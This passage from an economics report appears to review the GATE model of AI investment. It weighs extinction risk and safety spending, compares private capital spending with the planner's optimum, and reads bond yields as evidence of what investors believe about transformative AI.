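where c₀ is consumption at the start and u is the wellbeing it provides. It is best to keep using AI until

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a typical life at about $10 million. Over forty remaining years, that is $250,000 per year, or about six times yearly consumption per person.

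Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not use AI at all, because losing 2 percent of something worth six years of consumption is worse than gaining 10 percent. If the risk is 1 percent, people should use AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, η. Jones gives results for an η of 1, 2 and 3, and the same formula gives the row for GATE's default:

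| η | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.45 (GATE) | 9 | 2.4 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

If η is 1, wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer, so an enormous gain in consumption can justify an enormous risk. If η is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so people who are already fairly well off would gain little from more wealth but could lose a lot.

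### Longer lives as a reply

AI might also cure diseases. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a risk that people take once, when they adopt AI. The highest risk they should accept is

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if people survive)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and yearly deaths either stay the same or fall by half. The row for GATE's η again follows from the same formula:

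| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.45 (GATE) | 11% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies a far greater risk of extinction than infinite consumption does, because longer lives and extinction risk are, in effect, measured in the same units. A person who cares only about survival should accept some chance of dying in a catastrophe if doing so lowers their chance of dying from other causes by more.

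The best argument for developing AI quickly is that it could lower mortality. If AI can cut yearly deaths from 1 percent of the population to 0.5 percent, getting it a year sooner saves as many people, in expectation, as reducing the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. However, most of the people saved would be old, with fewer years left than average, and a medical breakthrough may not require AI that can do every job.

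The comparison also treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. With an η of 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the distant future, cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't reduce deaths. If AI does reduce deaths, the lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because the benefits of longer lives then extend to many future generations.

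### What catastrophe does to the planner's condition

Jones's models compare using AI with not using it. To get an investment share, the risk has to depend on how much the planner invests. Let h(I) be the chance of extinction in a year when AI investment is I, and let Sₜ be the probability that people are still alive in year t:

maximize Σₜ e^(−βt) × Sₜ × u(cₜ), where Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ × (1 − h(Iₜ))

Without the risk, the planner invests until the last dollar produces benefits worth one dollar today. With it, the condition becomes

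value today of the benefits = 1 + h′(I) × W

Here h′(I) is the extra chance of extinction from investing one more dollar in AI, and W is the monetary value of everyone's future life. The last term acts like a tax on AI investment. Benefits count only in futures where people survive.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. Applying that ratio to world consumption of roughly $80 trillion a year puts W at about $14,000 trillion. The ratio should be lower in poorer countries, where people need the money more. At the world's average consumption and GATE's η, Jones's formula gives a ratio about a quarter as high, which would put W nearer $4,000 trillion.

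At those values, GATE's $25 trillion of first-year spending would effectively cost $50 trillion if it raised the chance of extinction by 0.2–0.7 percentage points. A smaller increase would make it a bad investment. The rough estimate given earlier puts its gains at $20–35 trillion, at most $10 trillion more than it costs, and an extra risk of 0.07–0.3 percentage points would cancel that surplus.

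GATE's optimum omits this cost because people in the model always survive. Its utility function doesn't even say how much better it is to be alive than dead. To represent this, Jones adds a constant, ū, to the standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Adding the constant ū to each person's utility in GATE as it stands would change none of the planner's decisions, because everyone would receive the same ū under every plan. It matters only if investment can affect survival. Raising the discount rate to account for a fixed risk of extinction, as the *Stern Review* did, would make the planner value the future less but give it no reason to prefer investing in roads over data centers.

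Leaving out possible harms also weakens the argument that firms invest too little because others share the benefits of their research. In his review for Epoch AI, Golub notes that AI companies don't bear all the harm they could cause, including political instability and a loss of control over weapons or biological hazards. He considers it unclear whether the world does too little AI research, and slower development could be better for society.

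### Whether speed adds to the risk

These estimates depend on h′(I), which nobody has measured, and the total risk might not depend on speed. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers cited by Jones, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. If the risk is 5 percent whenever full automation arrives, reaching it in ten years instead of eleven exposes everyone to a 5 percent chance of losing one year of life, a loss worth roughly $4–15 trillion today. That would offset a substantial part of the gain from faster automation, but not necessarily all of it.

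Spending faster on AI could reduce the total risk of catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Phil Trammell argue that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious dangers but too poor to spend enough on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period. Their argument is strongest if the danger builds up with every year spent in the period, and much weaker if the danger comes from the arrival of very capable AI and safety researchers need time to prepare for it.

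In that case, waiting again has value. Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until people have made it safer. He cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that slower adoption can be optimal when a technology's harms are hard to reverse. A blog post that extends his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, calculates how long such a pause should last. Its author corrected the results in August 2025 after finding that the computer's search had settled on solutions that were only locally optimal. In the corrected results, a pause is optimal in some cases.

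### Paying to reduce the risk

The planner can also spend money on making AI safer. In Jones's model of this choice, AI will arrive in any case, and the best share of output to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk, and 180 years of consumption for the value of remaining life, the best share of GDP to spend is about 1.8 percent.

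His main estimate is much higher, at 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. He assumes that the risk is realized after ten years, that spending can eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The estimate counts only people alive today.

Jones then drew the uncertain values at random 10 million times. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. Spending nothing is best if the initial risk is only 0.1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the main estimate. Raising the maximum initial risk from 2 to 10 percent increased the average best share to 20.7 percent.

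For comparison, Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. That shows how much a society may sacrifice for safety, but closing shops is a proven way to slow an infection, and there is no comparable evidence about how spending affects the risks of advanced AI. His main estimate would amount to about $5 trillion a year in the United States, more than six times what the five largest technology firms are spending on capital in 2026. The model includes diminishing returns but no adjustment costs, so it doesn't account for the difficulty of finding enough safety researchers.

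Some of this money would count toward the AI investment share, since AI safety research is also AI research. A large optimal share could therefore be spent very differently from GATE's, with less going to chips and more to testing and safeguards. At the values of W used above, a $1 trillion safety program would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.007–0.03 percentage points.

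## What private investors spend and what it reveals

GATE's planner counts every benefit that AI brings to anyone, while the companies that build data centers count only what they earn themselves. Companies seeking profit would still spend as much as the planner if no firm were large enough to influence prices, people could trade every good and insure against every risk, and nobody helped others without being paid or harmed them without paying. Economists call this result the first welfare theorem.

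Erdil and colleagues used a planner in *GATE* partly to avoid guessing how the AI industry will be organized. They suggest that the planner's result may be a reasonable forecast if the main markets turn out to be competitive. The industry is some way from being competitive, and some of the departures push investment above the planner's level while others push it below.

Several factors lower private investment. Rivals copy new algorithms without paying for them. Customers keep much of the gain even when nobody copies anything. If an AI service saves a law firm $1 million a year and costs $100,000, the supplier doesn't count the other $900,000 when deciding how much to invest. A supplier with few competitors may also charge more, sell less and therefore build less than a social planner would.

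Other departures raise private investment. Firms that could harm third parties don't pay for that risk, as the previous section explained. They may also be racing for a monopoly. In a textbook contest, where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, n firms competing for a prize V together spend

V × (n − 1) / n

Five firms competing for a monopoly worth $2 trillion would spend $1.6 trillion in total, whether their spending brought better AI forward by five years or by five weeks. Part of the $2 trillion is profit that the winner takes from the losers, which is not a gain to society.

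Golub writes in his review for Epoch AI that winner-take-all competition in effect subsidizes research, because firms overinvest early to strengthen their claim on later monopoly profits. This gives him another reason to doubt that the world does too little AI research. He recommends adding taxes and subsidies to GATE to see how such distortions would change its results.

### The R&D wedge

GATE has an optional setting for only one of these departures, research benefits that spill over to others. The R&D wedge, ξ, is the factor by which the planner underestimates the effect of research spending. With the wedge switched on, the planner believes that software improves at the rate

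growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · (I/ξ)^λ

and makes the same mistake about hardware. If ξ is 10, the planner expects $10 billion of research to achieve what $1 billion would. The planner also never learns. It settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it even as research turns out better than expected.

(The formula that *GATE* prints for the return on an extra research dollar lacks a factor of 1/ξ. Taken literally, a wedge of 10 would make research look seven times more rewarding, so this is presumably a misprint.)

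Epoch AI found that the wedge alone barely changes the $25 trillion that the planner invests in 2025, but the wedge reduces investment much less than a real loss of benefits would. With GATE's λ of 0.14 and everything else unchanged, a wedge of 10 cuts the best research budget by 31 percent, whereas a firm that kept only a tenth of the benefits would cut its research budget by 93 percent.

### Why nobody invests $25 trillion

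Potlogea and Ho add psychological obstacles to those already mentioned (spillovers, uncertainty, regulation, taxes and the unknown cost of automating physical work). Investors may avoid risks whose odds they can't estimate, or assume that the future will resemble the present. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see.

The gap between GATE's optimum and actual spending may have no single main cause, because the effects of several obstacles multiply. The best first-year spending in GATE is roughly proportional to the value of faster automation. Suppose investors expect to keep a tenth of that value and think full automation has a 40 percent chance. If they also discount at 15 percent a year instead of 5, the value of income ten years away falls by another 60 percent. Together these assumptions reduce the best first-year spending from $25 trillion to about $400 billion, close to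 the $381 billion that the five largest American technology firms spent on capital in 2025.

The close match is luck, and many other combinations would fit as well. We can't tell from the level of spending why firms hold back, but the reason affects how much a planner should spend. If firms hold back because customers and rivals receive most of the gains, a planner should spend much more than they do. But if they doubt that full automation is possible, a planner with the same information would hold back too.

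### Working backwards from capital expenditure

Wachter and Wachter take actual spending as given and calculate how productive AI would have to be to justify it. Their economy has an AI sector and a sector for everything else, and each produces

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity and α, capital's share of income, is one third. Occasionally AI productivity jumps by a factor b, which they call a boom.

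Firms invest until the last dollar just breaks even. Investors in AI require 15 percent a year and a quarter of the equipment wears out, so that dollar has to bring in 40 cents a year. When productivity rises, each unit of capital earns more, and firms add capital until the last dollar again earns 40 cents. This gives the paper's central formula:

new capital ÷ old capital = b × (Ω_new / Ω_old)^(1/(1−α))

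where Ω = (1 − p) + p × b^(1−α)

As in the previous section, p is the chance of another boom in the following year. If p doesn't change, the second factor is 1 and the capital stock grows by exactly b. The required return and the rate of wear cancel out of the ratio, so one can infer b from the growth of the capital stock without knowing what return investors demand, as long as that return stays the same.

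To apply the formula, Wachter and Wachter need the size of the capital stock. They assume that the five firms' $155 billion of capital expenditure in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25 percent wear, the stock was then worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the firms spend a total of $2,452 billion, which has to cover one year of wear on the old stock, the expansion, and three years of wear on the larger stock:

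2,452 = 155 + 620 × (b − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × b

Solving for b gives about 2.7. The enlarged stock would be worth $1.7 trillion and would have to earn about $670 billion a year, including $420 billion to pay for replacements.

The estimate is sensitive to several assumptions, and 44 percent of the spending it is based on is projected for 2027. Wachter and Wachter calculate in a set of slides that the jump would be larger if most of the expansion came toward the end of the period, as it does in the data. It would be smaller if the equipment lasted longer, because firms would have started with more capital. It would also be smaller if firms were already building for the next boom. In the paper, they rule this out by assuming that nobody before 2028 foresees further booms, which they admit is unrealistic. If firms already saw a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size, the capital-ratio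 formula would give a b of only 1.9.

| Assumption | Implied jump in AI productivity |
|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's main estimate | 2.7 times |
| Most of the expansion comes late in the period | 3.4–5.0 times |
| 15% of AI capital wears out each year | 2.2 times |
| Firms already expect another boom with 50% probability | 1.9 times |

### From one boom to three

For the 2030 forecast, Wachter and Wachter also assume that in both 2028 and 2029 there is a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size the following year. They choose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event.

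| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Extra GDP | AI investment afterwards, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The extra GDP averages about 26 percent when weighted by these probabilities. Only the moderate scenario comes from investment data alone. The other two, which make up most of that average, depend on the assumed probabilities.

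In the moderate scenario, investment falls well below the $755 billion forecast for 2026, because firms that have finished expanding only need to replace what wears out. Spending could therefore decline after 2027 even if the boom was real.

The paper's introduction puts the extra GDP in the singularity scenario at about 40 percentage points, while the abstract and the results give 58. The 58 fits the sector shares, because if AI grows from 3.1 to 38.7 percent of output while the rest of the economy stays the same size, total output rises by 58 percent. The figures probably differ because the 58 percent assumes that firms have finished adjusting their capital, while in the paper's more realistic version they close only a third of the gap each year. At that rate, output would be about 40 percent higher in 2030 and would reach 58 percent a little later than the abstract says.

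After 2030 the yearly chance of a boom drops to 4 percent, a figure Wachter and Wachter derive from the stock market. Dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, are about 1 percent of share prices, and investors require a return of about 8 percent, so they must expect dividends to grow by 7 percent a year. A 4 percent chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives AI the same expected growth rate. This step is weaker than the first because it attributes the expected growth of the whole stock market to AI.

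In the singularity scenario, AI investment would be $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of today's US GDP or about 3 percent of today's world output. Even firms that had seen AI productivity jump three times in six years would invest much less than GATE's planner does in 2025.

### Bubbles and races

The calculation gives the jump that managers would have to believe in, which may not be the true one. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter call 2.7 both a lower bound and an upper bound. It is a lower bound on the jump managers believe in, because they may expect to earn more than the bare minimum, but it can be an upper bound on the true jump, because they may be too optimistic.

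Similar optimism in the late 1990s, for example, led investors to fund fiber-optic networks with far more capacity than customers wanted. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that the same will happen with AI. He expects scaling, the strategy of adding ever more data, chips and money, to fail and the data center bubble to burst. His prediction that scaling will fail looks doubtful after another year of rapid progress in AI. The bubble could still burst, because better models don't guarantee that customers will pay enough to cover $670 billion a year, particularly if competition drives down prices.

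Wachter and Wachter also consider a race, citing work by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz from 1980 on research contests in which the winner takes everything. To test how much this matters, they repeat the calculation for each firm separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor:

| Firm | Capital expenditure in 2022 | Capital expenditure, 2024–2027 | Implied jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 times |
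| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 times |

They conclude that the implied jump is high for every firm. But the firms could still be racing each other for market share, because a firm can expect its own business to triple by taking customers from the others. Suppose the five firms expect market shares that add up to 150 percent. Their combined plans would then be consistent with a market that grows 1.8-fold, not 2.7-fold, and a third of the new capital would be surplus. Oracle's figure most strongly suggests such a race, because Oracle is a small supplier trying to become a large one, which requires no great improvement in the technology.

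Spending could also understate what firms believe. Cautious managers may invest less than their own forecasts justify, and firms protecting a monopoly would deliberately build less. Nobody has compared the size of these effects with that of the race, so the 2.7 is best treated as an estimate of the beliefs implied by spending, which could be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

### Overvaluation that leaves something behind

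*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which investors overvalue AI and prices later fall, but the capital built in the meantime remains, so the bubble isn't necessarily a waste.

The mechanism depends on who receives the income. In his model AI capital does work that people used to do, which shifts income to the owners of capital. They save more as they get richer, so they become content with a lower return. In the long run the interest rate is

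R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is the return they would require if they had none, and θ measures how much wealth makes them want to save. A rich economy can therefore sustain a large stock of AI capital at a return that a poorer one would reject. Both the low-capital economy and the high-capital one are stable, with a threshold between them.

Investors who value capital correctly never take the economy from the low state to the high one, because the returns along the way don't justify the price. Overoptimism can do it. Caballero's investors believe that capital will earn x percentage points more than it really does, and correct themselves gradually:

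xₜ = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

where h₀ is the speed at which they first learn. If they begin by overestimating returns by 4 points and h₀ is 0.5, the error is 2 points after two years and 1 point after six. The high valuation meanwhile finances investment. If the capital stock crosses the threshold before the error has faded too far, it stays high after prices fall. Otherwise the economy slides back.

Workers in the high-capital economy earn higher wages but a smaller share of income. Capital owners pay for the transition by consuming less and by buying at prices that later fall. In this model, a society can end up with less AI capital than it might want even if private investors forecast correctly and research has no spillovers.

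Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how much overinvestment would be useful or where the threshold lies. Chips are also unlikely to be a lasting legacy of the boom. Wachter and Wachter compare the AI boom with American railroads, whose track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. About 63 percent of that track was abandoned, but only decades later, after cars and highways had replaced trains. If AI firms stopped investing, three quarters of their equipment would be gone after about five years. Power lines and buildings would last longer, but the stock of chips would survive a crash only if owners still found it worthwhile to replace them.

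### What interest rates should show

Bond markets provide a second check on what investors believe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed it in an online post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. The required-return rule from earlier in the report, with a yearly extinction risk h added, becomes

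real interest rate = β + η × g + h

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote the post, and they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

Under the rule, GATE's early growth implies interest rates far above actual bond yields. GATE has no bond market, which Erdil and colleagues regret because prices would have let them test the model against data. But with GATE's preferences and consumption growing by 23 percent a year, lenders would demand about 38 percent interest a year. Wachter and Wachter put the real yield on 30-year US government bonds at 2.7 percent in May 2026.

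Investors who merely consider a transformation possible would move rates much less. A bond that pays $1 in thirty years is almost worthless to people who will by then be extremely rich or dead, but it keeps its value if neither happens. A chance p of such a transformation therefore lowers the bond's price by the fraction p, and raises its yearly yield by −ln(1 − p)/30:

| Chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
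|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

A yield of 2.7 percent might thus combine 1.7 percentage points from ordinary factors with 1 point from a 25 percent chance of transformation. Real yields also depend on government debt, central banks and the age of the population, so nobody could confidently isolate that 1 point. By this reasoning, low yields are good evidence that investors don't consider transformation nearly certain, but poor evidence that they don't see a substantial chance of it.

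### Why rates might hardly move

The economics blog Marginal Revolution published one reply to Chow and colleagues' *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objecting that there are different types of economic growth. The type matters because, for example, an AI-developed treatment that adds twenty years of healthy life would give people a strong reason to have money in the future, however rich they were.

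In Wachter and Wachter's model, risk keeps the prospect of AI growth from raising the safe interest rate by much. A boom has a 4 percent chance of happening each year. Once AI dominates the economy, a boom nearly doubles consumption, so the chance of one adds about 3.7 percentage points to expected annual growth. If that growth were certain, the safe rate would rise by about as much. With a risk aversion of 3, it rises only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent. The rise is small because a safe bond is still worth holding for the 96 years in 100 without a boom, and cautious savers give the boom years little weight.

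The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of bonds, called the equity premium, rises by 3.1 percentage points. AI companies therefore face a higher cost of capital even though governments can still borrow cheaply. In the moderate scenario, where AI remains a modest part of the economy, the safe rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points and the equity premium hardly changes.

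Faster growth could lower government bond yields by making default less likely. Wachter and Wachter calculate that 2 extra percentage points of growth for thirty years would reduce US government debt from about 120 to 65 percent of GDP. This could offset 0.2–0.4 percentage points of any rise in the safe rate.

Interest rates also depend on who owns AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's share of AI labor will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete for wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially. In a newer paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6 to over 20 percent. In this model,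 the gains go to people who own risky assets, and the households whose saving determines the price of bonds expect to consume less.

In Caballero's model, interest rates rise while firms compete for money to invest, but end up lower once wealthy owners have more savings than they can easily invest. Taken together, these models imply that transformative AI could be consistent with almost any bond yield.

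### How yields respond to new AI models

Changes in yields after AI news may be more informative than their level. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examine US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simple theory, yields should rise if investors expect AI to make everyone richer soon.

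Bond yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later around each release. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters moved the date earlier.

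In the simplest model, the fall in yields after the average release means that either expected consumption growth fell by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because a risk aversion of 2 doubles the effect of growth on yields. Both explanations are hard to believe when the news is that AI is progressing faster, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which AI enriches people who save a lot or makes government debt safer.

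The finding holds up under many checks, including comparisons with central bank meetings and the removal of up to three releases. But thirty windows of thirty trading days add up to more trading days than the period contains, so the windows overlap heavily. This makes it hard to separate the effects of one release from those of the next, or from those of other news. Andrews and Farboodi address this with regressions and tests designed for small samples.

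Whether a model is open or closed seems to matter too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also studies open models, which anyone can download and modify, and finds that long-term yields fall after closed releases and rise after open ones. This would make sense if investors expected closed models to enrich a few owners who save most of their gains, and open models to spread the benefits more widely. It also means that the total effect of AI on yields is smaller than the effect measured from closed releases alone.

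Bond investors appear to take AI seriously, but their reactions don't show how much growth they expect, let alone whether current investment is too low.

### GATE's early path against the record

On GATE's default path, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and continues an enormous buildout in 2026. The five largest American firms actually spent about 0.35 percent of world output on capital expenditure in 2025, and a wider group of nine companies is spending a little under 0.9 percent in 2026. Real investors started low and increased spending quickly, while GATE's planner starts near its peak.

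If AI spending kept rising by 50 percent a year and world output by 5 percent in current dollars, AI spending would reach a fifth of world output around 2035. Investors who learn gradually could plausibly follow such a path even if GATE's estimate of the final payoff were correct. But few investment booms have grown that fast for so long, and revenue would have to grow enormously to pay for it.

Output has not accelerated either. US GDP in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.2 percent higher than a year earlier. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that increase, or 0.4 percentage points. This growth came from building data centers, whereas GATE's 23 percent for 2027 comes mostly from the work AI does once they are running.

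Ordinary economic growth so far is consistent with GATE's account of the technology. At actual levels of spending, training has not yet passed the point where GATE's share of automated tasks starts to rise, even after counting better software. But a model in which AI never affects the economy would have predicted the same growth.

A more demanding test of GATE is approaching. If training compute keeps following its long-run trend and software keeps improving at GATE's default rate, the share of tasks that AI can perform in the model starts to rise from 10 percent in the second half of 2027 and reaches 30 percent around the middle of 2029, an increase of about 11 percentage points a year. The effect on output would come later, because tasks that AI can do only by running for a long time are expensive at first. If firms still found by the early 2030s that AI could do few additional tasks despite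 the extra computing power, GATE's automation rule or its default threshold would be wrong.
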